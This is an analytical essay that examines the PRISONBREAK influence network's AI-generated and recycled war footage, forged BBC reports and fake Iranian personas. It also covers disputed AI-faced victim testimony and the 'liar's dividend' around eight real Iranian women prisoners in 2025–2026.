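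Recycled footage is easiest to identify when it is famous. During the June 2025 war, a TikTok compilation of bombs supposedly falling on Iran included scenes from Baghdad in 2003. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes how German fact-checkers used a reverse image search to trace the scenes, partly to a CNN video. A few seconds of an anonymous rooftop at night, posted by a little-known account the week before, are much harder to trace.

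Linvill told CBS News in June 2025 that AI was doing nothing that earlier technology could not do, only "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale". The balcony clips are an exception, because reusing a suitable existing video was cheaper and faster than generating one. It also left no strange bodies or moving walls for an investigator to notice. AI was more useful for scenes that nobody had filmed.

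### Forged news reports

On 16 June, @KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of what looked like a BBC Persian article. Its headline was "Officials flee the country; High-ranking officials leave Iran one after another", and it claimed that 90 members of the regime had left. The account added that BBC Persian had deleted the story within five minutes.

Readers who found no such article on the BBC's website would normally doubt the post. But the post said the article had been deleted, so its absence seemed to confirm the story. The BBC settled the matter by telling Fittarelli and colleagues that it had never published the article.

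The BBC also denied making two videos that network accounts posted under its name on 25 and 26 June. One summarised the war, with heavy traffic, petrol shortages and a government that its own allies had abandoned. The other, titled "Special daily summary of the attack on the regime's repressive forces", contained the Evin clip and other supposed explosions. Its false attribution to the BBC made it a forgery whether or not the explosions were real. No published evidence shows whether AI was used in the layout or narration of either video.

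The evidence is less complete for two reports that the network credited to Afkar News, an Iranian news site. On 23 June two accounts posted screenshots of the headlines with links. One headline announced the destruction of the Sarallah command, described as the centre of the Revolutionary Guards' machinery of repression in Tehran. The other read "Mr. Khamenei – Why have you been silent?" Neither link led to an article, and Fittarelli and colleagues found no archived copies.

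A dead link can also mean that a site removed a real article, and an Iranian outlet would have had good reason to remove one that criticised Khamenei during a war. Fittarelli's team also report no denial from Afkar News like the one they got from the BBC. Forgery is still more likely, because both articles are missing in the same way and accounts in the same network posted both, but this is an inference and has not been confirmed as the BBC cases have.

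A BBC spokesperson advised people to check links and URLs. That works against a fake website but not a screenshot, which has no link. The Afkar News posts also show that a link can be included just to make a post look credible, because most people will read the headline and never click.

Stories about leaders secretly fleeing seem to suit forged news reports. The people concerned would be expected to deny the story whether or not it was true, and a trusted broadcaster's name makes up for the missing evidence. Full Fact's *Fake BBC report claims Ukraine's first lady tried to escape abroad* describes a video in which a supposed BBC report claims that Olena Zelenska sought asylum to get away from her husband, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The BBC disowned that report too. Nothing connects it with PRISONBREAK.

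### The videos of 13 June

The posts from the first day of the war are the hardest to classify. They include videos of a burning military vehicle and of what the network said were military personnel on a Tehran rooftop. Fittarelli and colleagues counted at least nine such posts. They leave them unverified in their main text but describe them as "likely AI-generated" in a later caption. Counting nine more videos as AI-generated would almost double the number of AI items they describe individually.

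The caption appears under a still from a different account, @TelAviv_Tehran, as part of an argument that this account and the network behave alike. Calling the nine videos AI-generated makes the two look more similar. But the same passage describes the @TelAviv_Tehran video as "less overtly" AI-generated, which is also not a firm judgment. CyberScoop, which had the whole report, used the phrase "uncertain authenticity".

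The network's other posts are consistent with the burning vehicle being either AI-generated or real. Two days later, the network posted a video of a bank queue that was probably AI-generated, so it evidently had access to a generator. The following week, it passed off other people's footage as its own, so the vehicle could just as well be a real one from another day or another country.

Factnameh writes in *The First AI War* that it expected the usual flood of old pictures when explosions hit Tehran on 13 June, but found none. Residents had posted so much genuine, graphic footage that it left no gap for old material to fill. Instead, people were dismissing real images as fake, including one of a body in the rubble that some users said was from Syria. AI fakes appeared in large numbers only after Iran had fired back, within about a day, and many of the early ones showed destruction in Israel.

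This makes "likely AI-generated" a poor default assumption about a video of an explosion in Iran on 13 June. But it does not show that the nine posts were genuine, because Factnameh was describing what it saw on social media generally and could easily have missed a few posts from accounts with small followings. Real footage of Israeli strikes was plentiful, but the network also claimed to show unrest, which is a different subject. A genuine video of a vehicle hit by an Israeli missile would give a false account of events if its caption blamed rebels.

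AI videos of Iranian protests later became common. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven in January 2026, made by both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in total. But that was seven months later, during a different internet shutdown, and AI video generators had improved.

Judging each video separately, from the best copy available, would settle the question. Full Fact did this with the December 2025 compilation of supposed Israeli strikes, using the earliest copy it could find, which was much sharper than most. Experts concluded that three of the four clips were probably AI-made and that the fourth was probably real. A single label for the whole compilation would probably have been wrong about at least one clip, and a single label for the nine posts from 13 June could be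 wrong in the same way.

### How much of the output was AI-made

Leaving aside the posts of 13 June, Fittarelli and colleagues describe eleven items as wholly or partly AI-made: the Evin clip, the second Evin video, two bank-queue posts, the officials, the ambulance pictures, the Madrid billboard, the song and the three caricatures.

The researchers or other investigators have published specific signs of AI for only four of the eleven: the Evin clip, one bank-queue video, the officials and the song. The evidence is strongest for the song. The caricatures are plainly artificial, though a human animator could have made them. For the other four, readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

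Ten other items did not depend on AI, as far as anyone has shown: the three recycled videos, the two videos with borrowed sound and the five pieces of forged news. These counts can't be used to estimate how much of the network's output was AI-made, because Fittarelli's team chose the cases to illustrate the network's methods and has not published the total number of posts or the share that contained AI material. The team's statement that the network "routinely" used AI is reasonable, since the practice recurred from June to August, but it does not imply a particular percentage.

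## Invented Iranians and an AI news presenter

The network's accounts posted under the names of invented people, or personas. A persona can be as simple as a Persian name and a photograph copied from the internet. More elaborate ones have an AI-generated face and voice, which their makers pass off as a real person's. Other makers tell viewers that a character is AI-generated, as the artist behind the singer Nava did.

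News stories have often confused the PRISONBREAK accounts, an AI-generated presenter called "Sarina", and the Israeli project that films testimony with AI faces. The 53 PRISONBREAK accounts relied on names and copied photographs. Sarina appeared on a separate X account, @TelAviv_Tehran, which told its followers that she was artificial. No published evidence connects the PRISONBREAK accounts or Sarina with the Israeli project.

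### Copied photographs

Fittarelli and colleagues reviewed all 53 profile pictures and found that 30 hid the face partly or completely. They traced two pictures, including @jamsheidrezvani's, to stock photo websites. A large majority also appeared on Pinterest, where people collect and repost images. These included the picture used by @Nedakkkhal, the account that posted the video of officials carrying off resources.

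The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that many of the accounts had AI-generated profile photos. It also says the accounts were activated in early 2024, which is a year too early. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* adds that such photos often revealed the accounts as fake. Citizen Lab's report contains no such finding.

A reverse image search can find the original of a stock photo, but an AI-generated face has no original, so an investigator has to look for flaws in the image. The operators clearly had access to AI tools, but a picture of someone with their face hidden was free and gave a suspicious reader little to examine.

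The Pinterest pictures also looked normal, because a real dissident in Tehran might choose the same sort of picture. Other evidence is needed to show that the account holders were invented.

### Signs of a single team

The best such evidence comes from the partly masked email addresses. For about half the network, including @KarNiloufar, the domain started with "b" and had the same number of hidden characters. Fittarelli and colleagues could not identify it. It did not look like Gmail, Outlook or Hotmail, and it was the wrong length for the better-known btinternet.com. They suggest it was obscure, or possibly private to the operators.

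Matching masks do not prove that the domains are the same, because different domains with the same length and first letter can produce the same mask. A small provider might also attract people who care about privacy, but it is very unlikely that some 25 unconnected Iranians all picked the same one.

A more serious alternative is that the accounts came from a dealer. People who sell ready-made social media accounts register them in bulk and could easily use a domain of their own. The shared domain would then show that the accounts had a common supplier, but it would be weaker evidence of who wrote the posts. It would also help to know what addresses the other half of the network used, but Fittarelli's team does not report them.

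The accounts' long silence before January 2025, broken only by a few reposts, raises the same question. According to the published list, 32 of the 53 accounts joined in August or September 2023, and another nine joined in April 2023. Many people use X only to read, and the first anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death, in September 2023, would have given Iranians a reason to sign up, but neither fact explains why so many of the accounts started writing in the same month.

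The joining dates do not show that anyone was planning the operation in 2023. X lets users change their name and handle without changing the joining date, so the operators could have bought old accounts and renamed them. Fittarelli and colleagues write in their conclusion that the network had conducted an influence operation "since 2023", which goes further than their data support. The handles of two accounts that joined in April and May 2023, @vafa4587 and @persiancat4587, end in the same four digits. This suggests that somebody made up at least some of the handles together, though it could be chance.

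At least 75% of the network's posts came from X's desktop site, which the researchers could see because X sends the name of the posting software to the browser with each post. Many real people use X on a computer, especially at work, so desktop posting is not suspicious in a single account. Such a high share is unusual across a whole network, though, and a desktop computer is more convenient for someone running several accounts at once.

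The network also posted during what looked like office hours. Posting picked up at about 6 a.m. UTC, rose sharply from 7 a.m. and tailed off after 3 p.m., which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. at UTC+3. The drop in the early evening suggests that the accounts weren't real users, since people with jobs generally have more time for social media after work. Fittarelli and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent with real users "spontaneously posting at random times of the day", which is weaker evidence because real users sleep and so don't post at random times either.

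Two balcony videos from 20 June were exceptions. They went up at 8:48 and 9:02 p.m. in Tehran, according to the posting times X builds into each post's identification number. The network had told people to start shouting at eight, so someone apparently worked late to post videos of the supposed response.

Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* describes these as Israeli working hours. Tehran is only half an hour ahead of UTC+3, so the pattern fits an office in either country. Israel moves its clocks forward in spring and Iran no longer does, so comparing winter and summer posts might help show which country they came from, but Fittarelli and colleagues published only one combined chart.

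A single team working in an office would account for all of these signs, while innocent explanations would have to differ for each one. If the network were genuine, dozens of strangers would have hidden their identities, stayed quiet until the same month and then posted mainly from computers during the working day. About half of them would also have chosen the same unusual email domain, and many would have posted identical strings of hashtags. The email domain is the strongest evidence because Linvill's team did not use it to select the accounts.

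Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, and the evidence supports this. They also think a professional team "almost certainly" ran it. That is likely but somewhat less certain, since a well-organised group of exiles sharing an office could leave most of the same traces. Ynet credits the researchers with suggesting that an anti-government Iranian group might be responsible, but their report does not include this suggestion.

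Even if the team was professional, it need not have worked inside a government. Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) examines BlackCore, an Israeli company that builds fake profiles and amplifies content for paying clients. BlackCore also trained government employees in Angola, in a programme that included launching an influence operation under supervision. So a government can hire a company to do this work or pay it to train government staff.

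### Personas as witnesses

At 12:09 p.m. on 23 June, four minutes after @KarNiloufar posted the fake Evin clip, another account in the network claimed to have heard the explosions. Fittarelli and colleagues reproduce a similar post from 12:33. Investigators could compare the clip with an old photograph, but they had no way to examine a reported sound. The claim was also believable because, although the witness was invented, the bombs were real and people across northern Tehran must have heard them.

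Such posts probably made the clip more convincing, because a viewer could scroll down and find what looked like a neighbour confirming that the gate had exploded.

On 24 June, the day of the ceasefire, some accounts posed as Iranians who had not received their salaries. L'Orient Today reports that a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow had claimed an attack on several Iranian banks, which temporarily paralysed many financial institutions' systems. Some real Iranians may well have been waiting for their wages, and readers could not tell from a post whether its author was one of them.

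The personas' biographies gave no identifying details. The unpaid worker's profile, for example, did not say what the job was. A fuller life story would have been more persuasive, but someone would have had to write it and keep it consistent for months, and these accounts only had to sound like Iranians for the length of a post. Citizen Lab does not report that AI wrote the posts, although it would have been an easy way to produce them.

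The network's activity during the internet blackout could help show whether the account holders could have been ordinary people in Iran. The network shared at least 23 posts about the balcony protest from 20 to 22 June, while most Iranians were offline. If its daily output did not fall when the blackout began on 18 June, that would be strong evidence that its operators were abroad or had unusual internet access. Fittarelli and colleagues chart the posting history but do not compare output before and after the blackout began.

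### Sarina

@TelAviv_Tehran joined X in May 2025, a month before the war, and used the same name on Instagram. Its videos featured Sarina, supposedly a reporter from Iran, whose appearance and speech were entirely AI-generated. The videos mocked the leaders of the Islamic Republic, promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians, and called on Iranians to revolt. Other videos showed an animated Khamenei, in one as a fugitive in hiding and in another as a prisoner.

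Fittarelli and colleagues call Sarina a "deepfake persona", which is misleading because, as they note, the account described her as AI-generated. Their evidence for the disclosure is a single post. If someone downloaded a clip and shared it elsewhere, new viewers would not see that post and could easily take Sarina for a journalist unless the video itself carried a label.

As with the network's cartoons, viewers could know that Sarina was artificial without knowing who was behind her. Citizen Lab does not identify the people who ran the account either.

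The account was less open about using AI in its other material. On 23 June, also at 12:09 p.m., it posted its own AI-generated video of Evin Prison burning. Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention a label on this video.

### How strong the link was

Part of the case for a connection is that @TelAviv_Tehran and the network posted some of the same videos. Fittarelli and colleagues list five examples but do not give the order of posting. The identification numbers of the posts they cite fill that gap:

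| Shared video | Who posted first | Time until the other posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Evin clip | The network | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| *Downfall* parody | The network | 13 minutes |
| Montage of protests and executions | @TelAviv_Tehran | 6 minutes |
| Madrid billboard | @TelAviv_Tehran | 18½ hours |
| Fake "Baraye" | The network | About 3 days |

The Evin clip is very weak evidence of a link, because Israel's foreign minister shared it before @TelAviv_Tehran did and anyone following the news could have found it.

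The parody and the montage, which ended by claiming that Iran was looking forward to a "brave, new leader", are more revealing. An admirer of the network could have copied the parody within 13 minutes. But the next day the network posted the montage only six minutes after @TelAviv_Tehran did, so if they were copying each other, each must have been watching the other closely. A simpler explanation is that both got their videos from the same source, perhaps a common employer or just a public channel that both followed.

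The song is also useful evidence because it was obscure. The YouTube copy had only 466 views when Citizen Lab wrote its report. The captions on the two billboard posts were similar too, though @KarNiloufar had more than 18 hours to copy the wording.

The researchers' other main argument concerns purchased engagement, meaning likes and reposts bought from a seller who keeps accounts for that purpose. They examined a @TelAviv_Tehran post with 163 reposts. X let them see 83 of the accounts that had reposted it, and they judged that 70 of these fitted the profile of purchased engagement. All 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

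Two unconnected customers of the same seller would also produce a complete overlap. The "at least one" threshold is also low. An account that reposts for pay may share thousands of posts for hundreds of clients, and a single match among them would mean little. Fittarelli and colleagues do not say how much else the 70 accounts promoted. If the accounts promoted almost nothing except these two clients' posts, the overlap would be strong evidence of a common buyer.

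The criteria for identifying purchased engagement are also unpublished. If sharing the network's posts helped an account to be classed as purchased engagement, the perfect overlap would be partly circular. The 83 visible accounts may not have been typical of all 163.

@TelAviv_Tehran also differed from the network's accounts. It seems to have used a Gmail address, it opened later than nearly all of them, and some of its behaviour did not match theirs. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude with only medium confidence that the account and the network were in "at least partial coordination". That seems about right, and the link is too weak to support much of the argument about who was responsible. L'Orient Today omits this caution and describes all the fake accounts as linked to @TelAviv_Tehran.

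### The separate campaign for Reza Pahlavi

Around the time Citizen Lab published its findings, the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker exposed another Persian-language campaign. It promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, as the country's next leader. According to Dawn, people with direct knowledge of the project told the newspapers that it had recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X, Instagram and other platforms. The recruits used AI tools to write messages and generate content.

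Dawn reports that a private entity with Israeli government support funded the campaign, while L'Orient Today reports that a private contractor with that government's support created the accounts. Some of those involved felt pressured to promote Gila Gamliel, an Israeli minister who had hosted Pahlavi in early 2023.

During that visit, reporters asked Pahlavi how Iranians had responded to it. He told them to look at social media, where "the answer is right before your eyes". It is unclear whether the campaign had started by then, or whether Pahlavi knew about it. But the exchange shows how a politician can use invented supporters as evidence of public opinion. Finding out how many online supporters are real takes a lot of work. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the newspapers that restoring the monarchy was not a popular demand in Iran.

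Haaretz and TheMarker had insiders who could explain how people were hired and what they did all day, while Citizen Lab had a list of accounts and their technical traces but no source inside the operation. PRISONBREAK may also have recruited Persian speakers to work with AI writing tools, but no one has shown that it did.

The main overlap is that some PRISONBREAK accounts used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches. This is weak evidence of a shared operator, because Pahlavi's genuine supporters use the same hashtag and anyone impersonating opponents of the Islamic Republic would probably copy them. There may also have been other campaigns of this kind. Israel Hayom (2026) describes a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, runs against the Iranian government.

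Haaretz returned to the subject before Israel's 2026 election. Palestine News Network's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026), an Arabic summary of the newspaper's findings, describes about 1,600 accounts that had promoted Pahlavi the year before. Of these, 185 had engaged with Netanyahu's accounts since the election period began on 27 July. One supposed Iranian called the opposition leader, Yair Lapid, a traitor. On Instagram, accounts that had posted as Iranian supporters of Pahlavi began commenting in Hebrew on Netanyahu's videos. In November, Radio Farda's *هاآرتص* relayed another Haaretz report that fake Iranian accounts were urging Israelis to back Netanyahu on election day.

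Some of the 185 could be sincere, since a real monarchist might well see Netanyahu as an ally and use a translation tool to say so in Hebrew. Palestine News Network traces the suspicious accounts to both networks exposed in 2025 but does not name the accounts, so it is unclear whether any of the 53 PRISONBREAK accounts took part.

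## The claim about AI-generated Iranian victims

In April 2026 a claim spread online that an Israeli project was using AI to invent Iranian victims and build support for overthrowing Iran's government. At least one news story mistakenly attached the claim to PRISONBREAK. Fittarelli and colleagues describe no AI-generated victims in the network's output, and no published evidence connects the network with Generative AI for Good, the Israeli company the claim was about.

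The company makes videos that use AI-generated faces to present testimony about sexual violence. It says the testimony comes from real survivors, while some critics say the women are imaginary. In the same week, people also argued about whether eight Iranian women in a picture Donald Trump had shared were real. Those eight women are real, and one of them is under a death sentence.

### How separate stories became one

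On 21 April an X user named Abier Khatib posted a clip from one of the company's videos. Khatib wrote that the company "creates AI-generated portrayals of Iranian 'victims'" to stir support for regime change. The quotation marks around "victims" implied that the women were not real victims, but Khatib gave no evidence of that.

IBTimes UK embedded this post in a story with "Fake Iranian Victims" in its headline. The line below the headline credited Citizen Lab with uncovering an Israeli-linked AI operation, and the article described PRISONBREAK and the separate campaign for Reza Pahlavi. Generative AI for Good, which the headline was about, appeared only in the embedded post. Many readers would therefore have concluded that Citizen Lab had discovered the fake victims.

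The story also embedded a post by the American commentator Owen Shroyer, who asked why "they all have the exact same head shot". The post's date and description fit the eight women in Trump's picture, though Shroyer did not say who "they" were.

Citizen Lab could not have been reporting on the company's Iranian testimony. Its report came out in October 2025, the company launched its survivor project that December, and the testimony concerns events of January 2026. The company and the network could still be connected, but even hostile coverage has not reported a connection. Quds News Network's *Exposed*, a long attack on the company from a pro-Palestinian outlet, lists the company's ties to Israeli institutions and does not include PRISONBREAK.

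IBTimes UK reported that the fake Evin video appeared at 11:52 a.m., but it appeared at 12:05 p.m. The 11:52 post, by @kavehhhame, contained only text. The error makes the operators look 13 minutes faster than they were, which exaggerates the evidence that they knew about the strike in advance.

The story then credited the fake video with 46,000 views and 3,500 likes. Those figures belong to the second Evin video, which @KarNiloufar posted an hour later with a call to free the prisoners.

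That second video is one of the few known PRISONBREAK posts to show victims of the Iranian government. It combined AI-generated imagery with what Fittarelli's team calls "ostensibly real" footage of officials abusing detainees. Two days later, the network shared a montage of protests and executions, which the researchers do not describe as AI-generated. So the network seems to have used real victims to show abuse. Its invented people with grievances, such as the unpaid workers, appeared only in written posts.

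According to IBTimes UK, the Haaretz investigation of the Pahlavi campaign found a fake persona of an Iranian woman whose Telegram group invited real women to "share your story in a safe space". Fittarelli and colleagues report that @KarNiloufar's biography linked to a Telegram address containing the word "Womens". The two could be the same group, though neither source establishes this. If the operators did collect women's stories this way, they may have put those women in danger. There is no report that any of the stories reached Generative AI for Good.

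### Three kinds of synthetic victim

The phrase "AI-generated victim" can describe three very different things:

- An invented victim does not exist. Someone wrote the story, and software produced the person who tells it.
- A witness with an AI face exists and has agreed to speak, but wants to hide her identity.
- A real victim's likeness can appear without consent. The person exists and may have suffered terribly, but never agreed to appear and may never have said the words.

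An AI detector can't distinguish these cases, because the face on screen is synthetic in all of them. Someone has to find out whether the person exists, whether the words are theirs, and whether they agreed.

The fake "Baraye" video used AI-generated likenesses of the three once-imprisoned Iranian singers, apparently without their consent, to deliver a message they had not recorded. The singers are real victims because they were in fact imprisoned, though someone defending the IBTimes UK headline could point out that the video's images of them are AI-generated.

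The clearest example of invented victims in April 2026 came from outside the network. On 9 April Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, posted a picture that supposedly showed the aftermath of Iran's January crackdown on protesters. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify pointed out that the Persian shop signs were nonsense and the bodies had anatomical errors, and Yakoby deleted the picture. The killings were real. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), which documents abuses in Iran, has confirmed more than 6,700 deaths. Like the Evin clip, the fake picture gave people a reason to doubt a real event.

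Generative AI for Good has also recreated people who could not give consent. CTech's *Generative AI for Good*, a 2025 interview with the company's founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, describes a campaign that animated pictures of women whose partners had murdered them. Another project gave a voice to two children held hostage in Gaza. Relatives may have agreed on their behalf, but CTech does not report this. The company's assurances about consent in its survivor project are not evidence of consent in all its work.

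### The testimony of "Maral"

The survivor project, Hearing Their Voices, covers sexual violence in several conflicts. The company launched it at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 9 December 2025. UNITAR's *AI for Peace* (2025), the concept note for the launch, lists the UN's training institute and the Kigali Genocide Memorial as co-organisers. Their involvement gives the project some credibility, but it doesn't show that they checked the testimony.

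The Iranian testimony came out on 9 March 2026. Kayhan Life's *I Am Not Afraid* reports that the company released it with Iran House, an organisation that works with survivors. The woman, who uses the pseudonym Maral, says security forces arrested her during the January crackdown, and that men raped her and other detainees in groups over a week. She believes some of the men belonged to the Fatemiyoun, an Afghan militia allied with Iran. She also says she attempted suicide twice after her release.

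The abuse Maral describes is plausible. Justice Rapid Response's *Voices of Iran* lists rape, murder and torture among the findings of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, but these findings do not confirm what happened to her.

Maral is a real witness with an AI-generated face if the company's account is right, but she could be an invented victim if it is wrong. The video would look much the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

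The company has a serious case for making such videos. Mlamdovsky Somech told The JC (2025) that survivors stay silent because of stigma, shame and fear of punishment. An Iranian woman who accuses the security forces has good reason to fear punishment, since the people she accuses may still be in power. Journalists have long protected such witnesses by blurring their faces or filming them in silhouette, and viewers can't check those witnesses either. An AI face offers the same protection and lets the audience see a person speaking, which may help them listen to a story they would otherwise avoid.

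The company also says it is open about its use of AI. Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech that viewers should know exactly what is real and what AI has made, and Kayhan Life told its readers that Maral's face was artificial. On this view, the AI face hides a woman's identity as a blur would, and rejecting her testimony because of it would silence the women most in danger. As with Sarina, though, the disclosure can get lost when someone reposts a clip.

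Critics reply that a blur makes it obvious that a face has been hidden, while an AI face replaces it with expressions that may have come from the software. Viewers may believe Maral partly because of facial expressions that may not be hers. Quds News Network adds that the videos often mix synthetic material with authentic footage, which can make the testimony seem better documented than it is.

They also object to who is telling the story. Mlamdovsky Somech told CTech that the company had worked to amplify the Jewish and Israeli narrative since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Quds News Network says the company has worked with Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and with networks linked to Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. The video appeared nine days after Israel and the United States began bombing Iran. Stories of atrocities can quickly build support for a war, and the war may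 be over before anyone has checked them. The blogger Johnstone (2026) calls the project "AI-generated atrocity propaganda to manufacture consent for war with Iran".

The objection about checking seems stronger to me than the one about politics, but I should not let either settle whether she exists.

A true account can help make the case for a war, and another possible reason for the release date is the UN event in New York that followed it. Quds News Network calls the women "entirely imagined" but presents evidence only that outsiders can't verify their stories, not that the women don't exist.

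An independent investigator could do much of that checking without exposing Maral. The investigator could interview her in confidence, look at any medical records, compare her account with those of other detainees, and then publish what the checks found.

### Who checked it, and whose voice it is

It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Kayhan Life names the organisations that released the testimony but not the person who interviewed Maral or anyone who verified her account. SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), a page announcing an award for the project, says the testimonies "were collected ethically and with informed consent". It does not say who collected them, and informed consent does not show that they are accurate.

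At least two routes are plausible. The JC reports that the company works with women's organisations and that survivors can share their stories through its website. Iran House may also have been in direct contact with Maral, since its founder, Azadeh Afsahi, stresses culturally appropriate care for survivors in an interview with Jejune Magazine. The amount of checking could differ greatly between a counsellor who has known a survivor for months and a website form.

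Reports also differ on the voice. Kayhan Life says the video preserves Maral's "real voice, words, and testimony". But ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice technology free of charge, says in Leibowitz's *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations* that the project uses "anonymized AI-generated voices", which keep the tone and emotional weight of the testimony while removing the risk of recognition. The JC also says the testimony is translated into English with synthetic voices.

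These accounts may not conflict. ElevenLabs and The JC were describing the project at its launch, three months before Maral's video, and the makers could have produced hers differently. "Real voice" could also loosely mean that the story is her own.

The difference matters for her safety, because relatives, former cellmates or interrogators might recognise her unaltered voice even with a different face on screen. A synthetic voice would protect her better, which fits the project's purpose, but the audience would then see and hear nothing that came directly from her. The company could resolve the question by stating which parts of the recording are original.

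### Eight real women and the liar's dividend

On the morning of 21 April, Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces on Truth Social and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. The post included a screenshot of Yakoby's claim that Iran was preparing to hang them. The White House repeated Trump's message on X, and the State Department posted a translation on its Persian-language Instagram account.

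The next day an X account, @Jvnior, wrote that Trump was begging Iran not to execute "8 AI-generated women". Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group in Oslo, told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the women were real. Payne (2026) reports in *Fact Check* that the group found only one had been sentenced to death, though others faced charges that could lead to a death sentence.

Alimardani gives details of each case as it stood that week:

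| Woman | Situation in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Under a death sentence from a Tehran revolutionary court |
| Mahboubeh Shabani, 33 | Reportedly in prison on a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle |
| Diana Taherabadi | In the juvenile section of a prison; 15 at the time of her arrest |
| Ghazal Ghalandari, 16 | In custody at an undisclosed location |
| Venus Hossein-Nejad, 28 | Free on bail after a forced televised confession |
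| Golnaz Naraghi, 37 | Free on bail |
| Panah Movahedi, 24 | Missing since the protests of 9 January |
| Ensieh Nejati | No news since her arrest on 10 January |

Alimardani writes in one sentence that six of the eight women can be verified as real, but she also writes that all eight are documented political prisoners and gives information from Iran Human Rights on the other two.

The pictures had stylised black backgrounds and unnaturally smooth skin. They looked artificial because someone had altered them, probably with AI. Alimardani distinguishes this kind of enhancement, which starts with a photograph of a real person, from generation, which can produce a person who never existed. Retouching would also explain the matching head shots Shroyer asked about, since anyone can put the same background behind eight unrelated photographs.

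The episode is an example of the liar's dividend, the benefit a wrongdoer gets when real evidence can be dismissed as fake because fakes exist. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) dates the term to 2018. A wrongdoer can benefit without making a fake or proving that the evidence is one, as long as people know convincing fakes exist and checking the evidence takes longer than denying it.

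Iran's judiciary called Trump's post "fake news". It said some of the women were free and the others faced imprisonment at most. The judiciary was right that Iran was not about to hang all eight, but wrong about Hemmati, who already had a death sentence, and about Shabani, whose charge can carry one. Because the post exaggerated, the judiciary could deny the true part along with the false part. Quds News Network then repeated the denial as confirmation that none of the women faced execution.

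The judiciary confirmed that the women existed when it said that some were free and others faced charges. People on X claimed that the women were AI-generated, but the judiciary did not.

An Iranian embassy then used the confusion. On 22 April Trump announced that four of the women would go free and four would serve a month in prison, figures that Alimardani could not trace to any court filing, reporter or human rights group. Hours later the embassy in South Africa posted a grid of eight AI-generated women, saying that Iran would execute them the next day and thanking ChatGPT. The embassy labelled the pictures as AI-generated, but with the joke it encouraged people to think the real prisoners were AI-generated too.

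Earlier in 2026 Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, had shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guards base as human shields. The judiciary correctly identified the video as fake, then cited it to dismiss other evidence about the treatment of prisoners as enemy psychological warfare. The broadcaster removed the video, but too late to keep the judiciary from using it as an example.

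Iranian state media have also made fakes or helped spread them. During the June 2025 war, the X account of the state-affiliated *Tehran Times* posted a video of a ruined Tel Aviv, which Factnameh cites as an early example of AI-generated war content. So the government's complaints about AI fakes are selective, even when they are correct.

Opponents of the Iranian government have dismissed real evidence in the same way. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed about 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves, which some opposition accounts abroad called AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks found the photograph authentic.

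Some of these false accusations come with what looks like technical proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines supposed heatmaps that an X user posted to discredit photographs of a strike in Tehran on 1 March. Forensic heatmaps mark suspicious areas of an image, but experts who saw these thought they were not genuine, and one believed AI had made them. A second photographer had recorded the same scene from another position, which was much better evidence that the event was real.

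In another case, an account ran a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original *New York Times* photograph. Screenshots add their own compression marks, so the result was meaningless, but the account's thread drew more than 600,000 views.

It is harder to establish how much the liar's dividend changes what people believe. Alimardani argues that audiences faced with a mixture of real and synthetic material withdraw instead of getting better at telling them apart. Her main example is one reply to authentic footage of Iranian casualties, whose writer said that AI and manipulated headlines "has made me question everything". A single reply can't show how common that reaction is. Alimardani and Rigot also acknowledge that decades of official lies gave Iranians reason to be suspicious before AI images existed, so some of this doubt would exist without AI. Measuring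 AI's effect would require showing the same authentic evidence to people who had and hadn't already seen a fake, and comparing how many in each group believed it.

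## The calls for revolt, from the first strikes to the water crisis

PRISONBREAK accounts told Iranians that their government was collapsing and asked them to help bring it down. During the war the requests became more specific and more dangerous. On 15 June 2025 the network told people to take their money out of the bank. On 20 June it told them to shout from their balconies at a set hour, and on 23 June to go to a prison that Israel had just bombed.

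Criticising a government differs from calling for its overthrow, and both differ from telling people to act at a particular place or time. The network was at most criticising the government when it shared a water expert's warning that a Tehran dam would run dry. The fake "Baraye" called for revolution but did not specify how or when. In the Evin posts, the network told people where to go and assured them that it was safe.

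A true criticism does little harm even if the critic is invented, but following an instruction can get somebody killed, so it matters much more whether the person giving it knows the situation and shares the danger.

### From the first posts to the balconies

Before 2025 the accounts only reposted other people's material. Regular activity began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and posting peaked several times after that, including in March. Fittarelli and colleagues quote nothing from the nearly five months before the war, so the published examples can't show whether the network was already calling for revolt in March. If it was, the war gave an existing campaign new material. If it was only complaining about prices and officials, the calls may have been a wartime task.

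On 13 June, as Israel's first strikes hit, the accounts posted pictures of supposed unrest and burning military vehicles. The posts implied that the state was losing control, but Fittarelli's team reports none from that day that told readers to do anything specific.

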